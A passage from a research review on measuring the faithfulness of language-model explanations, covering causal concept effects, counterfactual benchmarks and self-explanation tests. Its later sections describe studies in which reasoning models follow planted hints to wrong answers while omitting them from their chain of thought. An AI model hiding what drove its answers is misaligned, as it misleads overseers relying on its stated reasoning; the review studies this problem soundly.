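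A better test is whether the pruned chains help models solve new problems, and they did so only in some cases. When Yu and colleagues used them as examples in prompts, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on a harder mathematics benchmark rose from 93.2% to 96.2% and its responses became about 77% shorter, but Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. When they trained small models on 1,229 chains, using pruned rather than unpruned chains raised one model's accuracy on that benchmark from 59.8% to 86.7% but lowered another's from 81.6% to 78.2%.

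### Reasons for calling a claim false

*Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to explanations of why a claim on social media is real or fake. Large language models wrote explanations in several steps, each checking the claim from a different angle, such as the reliability of its source. The contribution of a step is

Δ<sub>*l*</sub> = log *P*(prediction | all steps) − log *P*(prediction | all steps except *l*).

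When the prediction was correct, 42.85% of the steps had a negative contribution, meaning that the prediction became more probable without them. For incorrect predictions, the share was 41.55%. Wang and colleagues conclude that a correct answer does not guarantee a good explanation. But since the share of negative steps is about the same in both cases, it isn't much use for telling good explanations from bad ones.

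For gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that writes many steps, nearly half the explanations consisted almost entirely of steps with negative contributions. Each contribution is measured by removing one step while keeping the rest. Removing all the steps could have quite a different effect, so the model would not necessarily do better with no explanation.

To measure sufficiency, Wang and colleagues ranked the steps by contribution and counted how many they had to keep. Two steps were enough in about 2.8% of the explanations, and four or fewer in about 12.9%. These percentages may be too low because of the formula used, which requires the log-probability with the kept steps to be at least 0.99 times the log-probability with all of them. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying by 0.99 raises the threshold. If the full explanation gives the prediction a probability of 0.900, the kept steps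 must give it about 0.901, so the formula as printed would reject even the full explanation.

Larger models wrote the explanations, but the probabilities behind these scores came from a smaller model that the researchers intended to train. A step can therefore have a high contribution because it affects the smaller model's prediction, whether or not it influenced the model that wrote it. This makes sense for choosing training data, but it doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful to how the larger models reached their answers.

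Wang and colleagues used the contributions, together with a score for angles that recur across explanations of the same claim, to choose 200,000 training examples. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these was 92.28% accurate on one set of recent claims, compared with 84.12% when trained on all 598,000 explanations with correct answers. It also did better on the other three test sets. The comparison does not isolate the effect of necessity and sufficiency, however, because the selection also used the score for recurring angles. The scoring formula even penalises an explanation whose top three steps alone reproduce the prediction, on the grounds that its other steps are redundant.

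## Measuring the causal effect of concepts on a model's output

Deleting a word tells us little about a property that is spread over a whole text. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved et al., 2021) points out that a classifier can probably still identify the politician in a news article after the name is deleted. Its main example is a commentary on Donald Trump that uses adjectives such as "petty" and "vindictive". If a sentiment classifier calls it negative, the cause may be Trump or the adjectives, and a method that relies on correlations could wrongly suggest political bias. Deleting the name would not separate the two causes, because Trump's presence also influenced the choice of adjectives. We need to know what the classifier would have predicted if a concept, such as the politician or the tone, had been different.

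### Individual and average effects

For one text *x*, the effect of changing a concept *C* from *c* to *c*′ on the output of a model *f* is

E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′), *U* = *u*] − *f*(*x*),

where *u* is everything else about the case, such as the reviewer's evening at a restaurant. The average over possible texts is necessary because the same evening could have led to differently worded reviews. The average effect over all cases is

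E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*′)] − E[*f*(*X*) | do(*C* = *c*)].

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) illustrates this with a toy restaurant review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The table gives the paper's star ratings for this review and three edited versions. The last column shows the ratings from an invented model that starts at 3 stars, adds or subtracts 1 for the food and 0.5 for the service, and ignores the decor.

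| Edit | Star rating (label) | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3.5 |
| The lobster is terrible | 2 | 1.5 |
| The decor is lousy | 3 | 3.5 |
| The waiter is friendly | 5 | 4.5 |

Making the food bad lowers both the label and the output by 2. Making the decor bad lowers the label by 1 but leaves the output alone, so the model misses that evidence. (Most real classifiers give a probability for each rating, in which case the effect is a list of changes, one per rating.)

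Comparing reviews that happen to differ in food quality would give a different answer. Suppose that out of 100 reviews, 40 praise both food and service, 40 criticise both, 10 praise only the food and 10 praise only the service. The model's average output is 4.3 for the reviews that praise the food and 1.7 for the rest. The difference of 2.6 overstates the effect of food, which is 2 for every review, because reviews that praise the food usually praise the service too.

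### CEBaB's human-written edits

Abraham and colleagues built CEBaB to check such estimates against edited text. They took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to change one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people rated each text, and the majority agreed with the intended change for 99% of the edits. For a BERT model trained to predict the star rating, the table gives the average effect, in stars, of changing a concept from negative to positive.

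| Concept | Effect on the label | Effect on BERT's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT captured the real-world effects. That seems right for food and noise, but service affected BERT's output about 45% more than it affected the label, and ambiance 37% more.

They then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effects without seeing the edited reviews. As a baseline, they looked for another real review that appeared to have the desired concept values and compared the model's outputs on the two reviews. Only two of the six specialised methods matched this baseline on any measure.

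### Rewriting, removal and proxies

The most direct way to estimate a concept's effect is to rewrite the text and run the model again. This assumes that the rewrite changes only the concept and whatever should change with it. That is difficult even in the lobster review. When the editor made the waiter friendly, they also changed "but" to "and", because "excellent lobster, but friendly waiter" would sound odd. If the model treats "but" as a sign of a complaint, the measured effect includes its response to that word.

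Language models can do the rewriting more cheaply than people. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to change one concept in a text while keeping confounding concepts the same, and reported excellent results. Because running a large model for every explanation takes a lot of computation, they also developed a matching method, which finds a similar existing text with the desired concept value.

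CausaLM instead removes the concept from the model's internal representation of the text. A copy of the language model gets extra training in which one component learns to predict the concept from the representation, while the copy learns to make that prediction fail. Further training tasks make the copy retain chosen *control concepts*, so that removing information about the politician, for example, does not also remove information about the adjectives. A new classifier then learns the task from the altered representation. The estimated effect is the difference between the new classifier's output and the original's.

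This avoids writing a counterfactual text, but the researcher needs a causal graph to choose the control concepts, and a poor choice can remove too much or too little. The two classifiers may also differ for reasons unrelated to the concept, since they were trained separately. CausaLM can estimate the effect of removing a concept, but not of reversing it. In the toy example, leaving out the lobster lowers the label from 4 to 3, while making it terrible lowers it to 2.

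Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, train a second model, the proxy, to imitate the first under changes of concept. Let *N* be the original model, *P* the proxy, *x* a review and *x*′ a version with one concept changed. The proxy learns to make

*P*(*x*) ≈ *N*(*x*) and *P*(*x*, *t*) ≈ *N*(*x*′),

where *t* is a special token that stands for the change, such as "make the service negative". After training, the proxy can estimate the effect from *x* and *t* alone. Another version replaces the token with part of the proxy's internal state, copied from a review with the desired value.

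The proxy still needs pairs of reviews for training, and its accuracy depends on their quality. For BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74, measured as the distance between the true and estimated effects. The token-based proxy reduced this to 0.63 when trained on real reviews matched by their concept labels, and to 0.45 when trained on human edits. An older method hardly improved when given the same edits as extra data, so the gain probably came from training the proxy to imitate the model's response to each change.

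A proxy's explanations of the original model can also be wrong for reviews unlike those the proxy was trained on. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the original model with the proxy, since it predicts the ratings about as well. That would remove the mismatch between the two models, but the proxy's explanations of its own behaviour would still contain errors.

### Texts generated from a known causal model

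CEBaB has short reviews, only four concepts and simple relationships between them. Its edits also show how people think a review should change, which may differ from how it would have changed. To avoid relying on editors, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, specify a *structural causal model* and generate the texts from it. In this kind of model, an equation determines each concept from its causes and random noise.

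One of their three datasets consists of interviews with nurses. The equation for a nurse's department is

*D* = 0.5*G* + 0.4*R* + 0.4 + ε,

rounded to a whole number between 0 and 3. *G* is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, *R* is a number from 0 to 3 that stands for race, and ε is the noise. Family practice is 0, intensive care 1, psychiatric care 2 and emergency care 3.

In one of their examples, James is an African American man (*R* = 0) who works in psychiatric care. If his noise value is 0.9, the equation gives 1.8, which rounds to 2. To construct the counterfactual in which James is a woman, we keep the noise at 0.9 and set *G* to 0. The equation then gives 1.3, which rounds to 1, so the nurse works in intensive care, as in their generated counterfactual. The change passes through all the other equations in the same way.

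GPT-4o then writes the interview from the concept values, a conversation template and a few facts about the nurse. Both versions use the same template and facts. GPT-4o runs at zero temperature, where it always picks the most probable next token, so random wording adds no further differences.

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and the HR department | No violence, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
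| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Job applicant's personal statement | One of three grades | 998 |

In the disease data, the disease causes the symptoms, whereas in the other two datasets the person's characteristics cause the label. The equations are not meant to describe the world accurately, and they clearly don't when they treat race as a number from 0 to 3. Toker and colleagues argue that this does not matter for testing explanations, because the aim is to predict how a model responds to a text, regardless of how the text was produced. I think that is right, provided the text expresses the concepts. Human checkers could find or infer 97.9% of the concept values in the interviews and all of them in the medical posts, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. If a statement never indicates the applicant's race, changing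 the race may have no effect simply because the model cannot detect it.

### How far the best method falls short

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models, all of them old by 2026 standards. They trained three small models (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5-1.5B) on the generated data, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without further training.

One of their two scores is an error distance, which combines errors in the direction and size of the estimated effects. The other is *order-faithfulness*, the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect on a class's probability. Suppose changing a nurse's gender raises the probability of physical violence by 0.20 and changing her age raises it by 0.05. A method that assigns these changes 9 and 3 gets the order right, even though its numbers are not probabilities.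 Without ties, random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Method | Error distance (0 is best) | Order-faithfulness (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching with a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with general sentence representations | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with an untrained-for-the-task DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
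| Rewriting by Gemini-1.5-Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept from the representation (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method thus gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. An easy case also lowers its average error. The method uses DeBERTa to find similar texts, and its error is only 0.16 when it explains another DeBERTa model trained on the same task, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4o. On the CV data, rewriting had a lower error for GPT-4o than this method (0.43 against 0.50).

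The eighth method, ConceptShap, ranks concepts by their overall importance and does not explain individual predictions. The task-trained matching method again did best on average at this kind of ranking, but it could still miss an important concept. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's CV grades, but the method's top three included age instead of race.

Rewriting did much worse on LIBERTy than on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain that people and language models both tend to make small edits, so language models scored well on CEBaB partly because they edit as people do. In LIBERTy, changing James, a nurse, into a woman also moves the nurse to intensive care, which Gemini cannot infer from one interview. A rewrite that changes only gender may still be a good test of the model's direct response to gender. Some of what LIBERTy counts as error therefore comes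 from measuring a different effect.

The prompt may have contributed a little to Gemini's error. Toker and colleagues say they used the best of four prompts, one that specified which concepts Gemini should hold fixed and which it might need to change, but their table ranks it third on both measures. The best prompt was labelled "Fix All", although its wording lets Gemini adjust causally linked concepts. Switching to it would have reduced the error by only about 0.03, far too little to equal the best matching method.

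They also measured each model's sensitivity to each concept by adding up the absolute changes in its class probabilities. They report that GPT-4o and Llama were less sensitive to demographic concepts and suggest that post-training reduced this sensitivity. The evidence for that explanation is weak. On the interviews, GPT-4o was more sensitive to race (0.724) than any other model, and more sensitive than the causal model implies (0.484). On the CVs, it was also much less sensitive than the causal model implies to certificates (0.227 against 0.599) and volunteering (0.251 against 0.586), which are not demographic concepts. A simpler explanation for much of the low sensitivity is that GPT-4o and Llama were never trained on data containing these invented effects.

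### Graphs built from chains of counterfactuals

In all this work, the researchers choose the concepts in advance. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, have the language model propose them, then draw a graph of how they influence each other and the output. The procedure has four phases:

1. The model classifies the texts, and its outputs replace the labels.
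2. The model compares texts from different classes and proposes concepts that distinguish them. It then records, for each text and concept, which classes the concept supports. A headache, for instance, might support both migraine and sinusitis.
3. The model repeatedly rewrites each text to change one concept at a time, starting each rewrite from an earlier version. "I feel a strong headache that gets worse in the light" might lose its reference to light.
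4. A causal discovery algorithm infers arrows between the concepts and the output from patterns of dependence in the expanded data.

The procedure accepts a rewrite only if the chosen concept changed as intended and no more than one or two others changed with it. It retries failed rewrites up to five times. This keeps the edits small but could also hide some of the structure the graph is supposed to show. If changing one concept really changes the model's reading of three others, the procedure will reject the rewrites that reveal this.

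They applied the procedure to Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. On LIBERTy's medical posts, all three models generated similar concepts, such as fever, facial pressure and sensitivity to light, but the arrows between the concepts differed from model to model. On film reviews, the concepts differed too.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues had no correct graph to compare against, so they tested whether the concepts with arrows pointing directly to the output could predict it. A simple regression on these concepts correctly predicted 63% to 67% of the diagnoses and 80% to 84% of the film-review sentiments. Other sets of concepts averaged 56% to 61% and 75% to 78%. This average is fairly easy to beat, because it includes very small sets and excludes any set containing all the concepts the graph selected. But the graph's set was also among the top three in at least half of the test rounds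 for every model and task.

### Does the graph describe the model?

The graph reflects something about the model, since the model produced all the outputs and the procedure deliberately changed its inputs. But the procedure also imposes some of the graph's structure. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues require every path from the text to the output to pass through the concepts, so the graph cannot show that the model used anything else.

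In their third task, the models chose the better of two answers to a question, and swapping the order of the answers changed the choice in over 30% of cases. Order therefore affected the output, but it is not among the concepts listed for this task, which are qualities such as clarity and practicality. The researchers balanced the data by presenting each pair in both orders, which stops order from distorting the graph but also removes a real cause of the model's choices from the explanation.

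The concepts are also close to being answers themselves, since each concept's value records which classes it supports, according to the model. These values should therefore be expected to help predict the class. For film reviews, gpt-oss-20b proposed "Recommendation" and "OverallQuality", which are nearly synonyms for positive sentiment. The model also gave these values in response to separate prompts, and it may not have computed anything like them when it classified the review.

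For now, I would read the graph as a summary of the model's behaviour. Such a summary can still be useful, for example to warn a hospital that a model relies heavily on fever. A stronger test would be to use the graph to predict how the output changes when someone edits a concept in new texts, then check the prediction. Even if the prediction were correct, testing whether the model represents the concepts internally would require intervening on its internal states. As the data grew, the graph stopped changing for Gemini and Qwen, but small changes continued for gpt-oss-20b.

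*Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)* (Zečević, Dhami and Kersting, 2026) proposes rules for turning a structural causal model into an explanation that people can read. The procedure explains why an individual case turned out as it did by working recursively through the model's graph, using the causes and the signs of their effects. For our invented restaurant model, such an explanation might be that the lobster review scored above average because the food was good, despite the bad service. The rules separate direct from indirect causes, and Zečević and colleagues extend them from linear models to processes that unfold over time.

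The procedure was developed as an alternative to asking a language model for an explanation, which often produces fluent text that does not match how the data arose. Its explanations are tied to a causal model of how the data arose, not of how a neural network classifies that data. One could apply the same rules to a graph of a network's concepts, but the resulting sentences would repeat any mistakes in the graph, and readers would find those mistakes harder to spot in fluent prose than in a list of arrows.

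## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

A much easier way to get a rationale is to ask the language model for one. It will nearly always give reasons, usually in fluent prose. But these *self-explanations* come from the same model, so they need checking like any of its other output.

### Before the answer or after it

Suppose we ask a model for the smell score of the gueuze review and for its reasons. If it gives the score first, the explanation cannot have caused the score. The explanation may still be accurate, because the model can draw on the review and its own earlier processing. But a model that has only learned what people tend to say about beer could write the same explanation.

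If the model writes its explanation first, as a chain of thought, it computes the score from both the review and the explanation. The explanation can then be a cause of the score, but it may not be, because the model may base the score on the palate sentence in the review and reach the same score whatever it has written. The explanation can also hide the real cause, as in the film review where the selector relied on "Iran" but passed on only "disappointed". Here, the palate sentence might lead the model to write that the aromas are pleasant, and that remark might then determine the score.

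Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) distinguish these questions in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They use *causal faithfulness* to mean that the answer depends on the explanation, and *explanatory faithfulness* to mean faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Most of the tests below concern explanatory faithfulness.

### Inserting a word

One test adds a word to the input and, if the model's answer changes, checks whether its explanation mentions that word. For example, Camburu's sentence about a woman walking her dog in the park implies that a person is in the park. If inserting "empty" before "park" makes the model answer that the two sentences contradict each other, its explanation should mention "empty".

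An early version of this test scored a model by how often its explanation contained the inserted word, counting only cases where the word changed the answer. A model could get a perfect score by copying out the whole input. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, therefore use all the cases and compute the correlation between whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word, both treated as yes-or-no variables. Suppose the word changes the answer in 100 of 1,000 cases, and the explanation mentions it in 60 of those 100 and in 270 of the other 900. The early score is 60%, but the correlation is only 0.19, because the explanations also mention the word in 30% of the cases where it made no difference.

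The study covered 62 models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half were only pretrained, and the other half were the same models after training to follow instructions. Larger models scored consistently higher. Instruction training had no clear effect, and the group that did better varied by dataset. Much of the difference was due to length, since longer explanations mention more of the words that mattered and more of those that didn't.

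The test covers only influences that the researchers inserted. Most random adjectives make a sentence odd, so they kept the 5% of insertions that read most naturally. They also counted a mention only if the explanation used a form of the inserted word, so an explanation that nobody was in the park would count as not mentioning "empty".

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds a similar trend with size when models explain their answers by editing the input to change them. Larger models succeed in changing their own answers more often, and their edits agree better with human rationales. This may reflect better self-knowledge, but being better at the task should also help a model write edits that would change any competent model's answer, including its own.

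### Planting a hint

Some tests use hints that a real user might give. Researchers add a remark favouring a wrong option to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor thinks the option is correct, and compare the model's answers with and without the remark. If the answer changes to the hinted option, they check whether the model's explanation acknowledges the hint. The comparison is needed because the model might choose the same wrong option even without the hint.

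Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a shorter answer. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), which extends the test to more model families, they showed that such models fail to acknowledge hints even in the chain of thought. *Lie to Me* reports a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, within the range that Chen and colleagues had reported.

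*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which one of 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, the model mentioned the hint in neither its chain of thought nor its answer text. Someone who read only the answer text would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. When the hint involved unethical information, the model acknowledged it only in the chain of thought in 62.7% of cases. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the model acknowledged it in both places in 58.8% of cases.

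By that measure, the professor's opinion was the most openly acknowledged kind of hint. But *Lie to Me* reports lower faithfulness for hints based on social pressure than for hints based on breaking rules, in every model family. Both results may be right, since requiring an acknowledgement in both texts is a different criterion from accepting one anywhere. Hint tests depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, and for that reason Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) left them out of a comparison of faithfulness tests in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*.

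Another problem is that better models follow fewer misleading hints, which leaves the test fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a vanishing signal. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic, despite having full access to the model, conceded that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

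On this evidence, there is good reason to rerun a question without the hint when the chain of thought mentions it, but the answer may depend on the hint even when the chain of thought doesn't. The tests also don't cover models that have a reason to conceal something. Mayne and colleagues consider it an open question how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness in those cases.

### Three named factors and their measured influence

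People who supervise a model often want a short list of what mattered most to its answer. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested such lists in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, a study from the bank BNY, using two tasks with 100 synthetic inputs each. In the first, a model reads a client profile with 18 fields, such as age and financial goals, and recommends one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it reads a prompt that contains an ordinary request and three or four risky passages, then rates the risk from 1 to 5. The passages come from eight categories, including profanity and attempts to extract data.

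The model also had to choose the three factors that influenced it most from a fixed list and rank them. When models could use their own wording, about 90% of the entries changed between repeated queries. The fixed list reduced this to about 24%, which is still a fair amount for explanations of the same decision.

To measure necessity, Pawar and colleagues changed one factor, for example by moving a client's age to the opposite end of the scale or deleting a risky passage, and ran the model three times. The necessity score is the share of runs in which the output changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept the factor and removed the rest, replacing the other 17 client fields with "unknown" or deleting the other risky passages. The sufficiency score is the share of runs in which the output stayed the same.

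The table averages results over eight "models", but only five are distinct, because GPT-5.4 is counted once at each of four levels of reasoning effort. It therefore makes up half of each average. The other four are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| | Advisor task, necessity | Advisor task, sufficiency | Risk task, necessity | Risk task, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
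| Correlation between stated order and measured scores | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.431 | 0.580 |
| Responses where an unnamed factor outscored a named one | 57.6% | 58.1% | 25.8% | 8.9% |

The correlations compare the order of only three items. A perfect order scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5. The lists for the advisor task therefore scored lower on average than if each had contained one such swap. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.014 (Haiku's necessity order on the risk task) to 0.755 (Gemini's sufficiency order on the same task).

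Some disagreement was unavoidable because models had to give a single ranking based on both whether changing a factor would change the outcome (necessity) and whether the factor alone would determine it (sufficiency). On the advisor task, the necessity and sufficiency orders of the named factors correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so no single ranking could have matched both well.

The rates in the second row are also hard to compare, because the tasks differ greatly in how much the model can leave out. After the model names three fields in a client profile, 15 remain. If no scores were tied, a model naming fields at random would almost always leave out a stronger one, so 58% is far better than chance. A prompt with four risky passages has only one left over, and a prompt with three may have none. The 8.9% rate is also partly due to low scores overall. One risky passage by itself rarely reproduced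 the original rating, and a tie at zero does not count as an omission.

Still, models omitted fields that mattered on the advisor task. The strongest unnamed field had an average necessity score of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the field that models named first and well above the 0.482 of the one they named third. Picking the highest of 15 scores, each from three runs, will favour scores that are high by chance, but probably not by enough to remove the gap with the third-named field. The three strongest unnamed fields averaged 0.561, compared with 0.584 for the three named ones.

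On the risk task, models cited jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's restrictions) in their explanations more often than any other category, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more influence on the rating by both measures. Counting how often the explanations mention each risk would therefore give the wrong idea of which risks drive the scores.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose its factors but did not steadily improve their order:

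| Reasoning effort | Stronger factor left out, advisor task | Stronger factor left out, risk task | Necessity correlation, advisor task | Sufficiency correlation, advisor task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 25% | 0.194 | 0.288 |
| Low | 60% | 12% | 0.428 | 0.515 |
| Medium | 48% | 9% | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| High | 40% | 3% | 0.353 | 0.498 |

Omissions here are identified by the sufficiency measure. They could fall because the explanations improved, or partly because a model that reasons more is less likely to reach the same decision from one field alone, which would produce more ties at zero.

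All these scores depend on the size of the change. The factor named first had a necessity score of 0.706 when the researchers replaced a risky passage with one from a contrasting category, but 0.311 when they replaced it with another example of the same risk. Changing one factor at a time can also miss factors that overlap, like the two sentences that each praise the aroma. For instance, a client's net worth and investible assets may substitute for each other.

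### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict with a different test. They reason that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. The procedure works as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer, for example by diagnosing a patient with heart disease.
2. The researchers find a real case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and chest pain.
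3. Another model, the *simulator* (their term is "predictor"), sees the first question and answer and guesses how the original model will answer for the second case.
4. The simulator guesses again, this time with the explanation.

If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the simulator's accuracy without explanations and *A*<sub>1</sub> its accuracy with them, the score is

(*A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>0</sub>).

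A simulator that improves from 70% to 79% has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the explanations score 0.3.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, mostly about health, employment and income, and averaged the results over five simulators. Every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Some of the remaining error is unrelated to the explanations, because models don't always give the same answer twice. For Qwen3-32B, the score was 35.6%, and even a simulator that always guessed the model's most likely answer could have reached only 77.8%.

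The score varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset and 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five simulators guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models, 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model and 12.9% for the smallest Gemma model.

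Model size mattered less than in the word-insertion test. Scores rose steadily with size across the six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise for Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. Mayne and colleagues suggest that greater size stops improving scores beyond a modest level of ability.

An explanation might also help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Scores fell in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, they fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. The fall is evidence that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. But around nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanations came from a different model, which had no access to what the first one computed.

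These results are compatible with those of Pawar and colleagues, because an explanation can be useful without naming the strongest factors in the right order. Suppose a diagnosis depends mostly on chest pain, then on angina during exercise, then on age, and the explanation names chest pain, age and cholesterol. Pawar and colleagues would count angina as a stronger factor left out. A reader would still predict better when chest pain or age changed, and would go wrong mainly when angina did. Ordinary prose can also include the direction of an effect, such as higher risk for older patients, which a list of field names omits. And a gain of a third leaves two-thirds of the errors in place, which is consistent with the omissions on the advisor task.

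### Self-explanations against measured attributions

If much of the benefit comes from general information, a reader might do as well with a plain statement of which input text mattered. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, made this comparison with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered questions about short passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. A program measured which text mattered by altering parts of the passage and recording how the answer changed. A template turned the result into a sentence, such as a statement that the model mainly relied on a certain line.

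The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Explanation after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence or words, rewritten fluently | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
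| Most influential words, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Explanations written after the answer were much less useful than a quoted sentence, and smoother wording did not help. Chains of thought did best, but they could hint at the model's answer to the second question, an advantage that has little to do with faithfulness. In one example, the second question was when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain of thought included a remark that the passage doesn't mention this office, which practically gives away the model's answer that the passage doesn't say.

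To test how much of the gain was specific to the model, Hong and Roth used one model's chain of thought to predict another's answers. Llama's chains raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for those of the other two models. About three-quarters of the gain from Llama's chains therefore came from information about the passage.

### Training models to report what influenced them

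Cheah and colleagues tried to train the missing ability directly, using Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan did so to be helpful. If we add that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model may instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit, and its explanation should then mention "secretly". The researchers also used hints, such as a remark that the user's teacher believes the answer is A.

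The Llama and Qwen models were first trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between these answers and the real changes rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the same models had to explain a decision in prose, they often wrote that the word made no difference, so learning to detect an influence when asked about it had not taught them to disclose it in their explanations.

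The next method used reinforcement learning, rewarding an explanation if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer or left out one that had not. On inserted words, the correlation between mentions and influence reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. For hints, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but these are the same figures it reports for the yes-or-no training, so it is safer not to rely on them.

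It is hard to tell whether the models became better at reporting or only better at this test. A Llama model trained on inserted words scored 0.18 on hints it had never trained on, which suggests it learned something slightly more general. But training on hints did not help with inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The explanations also became shorter, which makes them less likely to include something irrelevant but gives a human reader less context.

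A more serious doubt is that Cheah and colleagues computed the influence labels only once, from the model before training. Training can change a model's decisions as well as its explanations, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from decisions moving towards the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the trained model's decisions or the original ones. If it used the original ones, a high score would show that the trained model's explanations describe the model before training.

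In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used old labels of this kind, taken from the original Qwen3-8B, to train the model to state how its answer would change without a given cue, such as a hint. A penalty kept the trained model's behaviour close to the original's, but it still drifted a little. Surprisingly, where the two models' behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation fitted its own behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for judgements of people's conduct and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better.

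They also copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to another. When a copy shifted the answer, the explanation tended to shift in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence than a high test score that the explanations report what influenced the answer, because imitating the labels would not produce it. However, the task was easier than the one in Cheah and colleagues' second experiment, because the question names the cue and the model does not have to find the influence itself.

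Other researchers are extending this kind of training. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning helps models describe themselves in formats they were not trained on. *Self-CTRL* (2026) treats faithfulness as agreement between what a model says about its behaviour and what it does in a separate conversation. For example, a model that says it refuses discriminatory requests should refuse such a request when it receives one. In principle, training could produce that agreement by changing the model's behaviour instead of its description. That may be desirable, but it would not show that the model had become better at describing itself.

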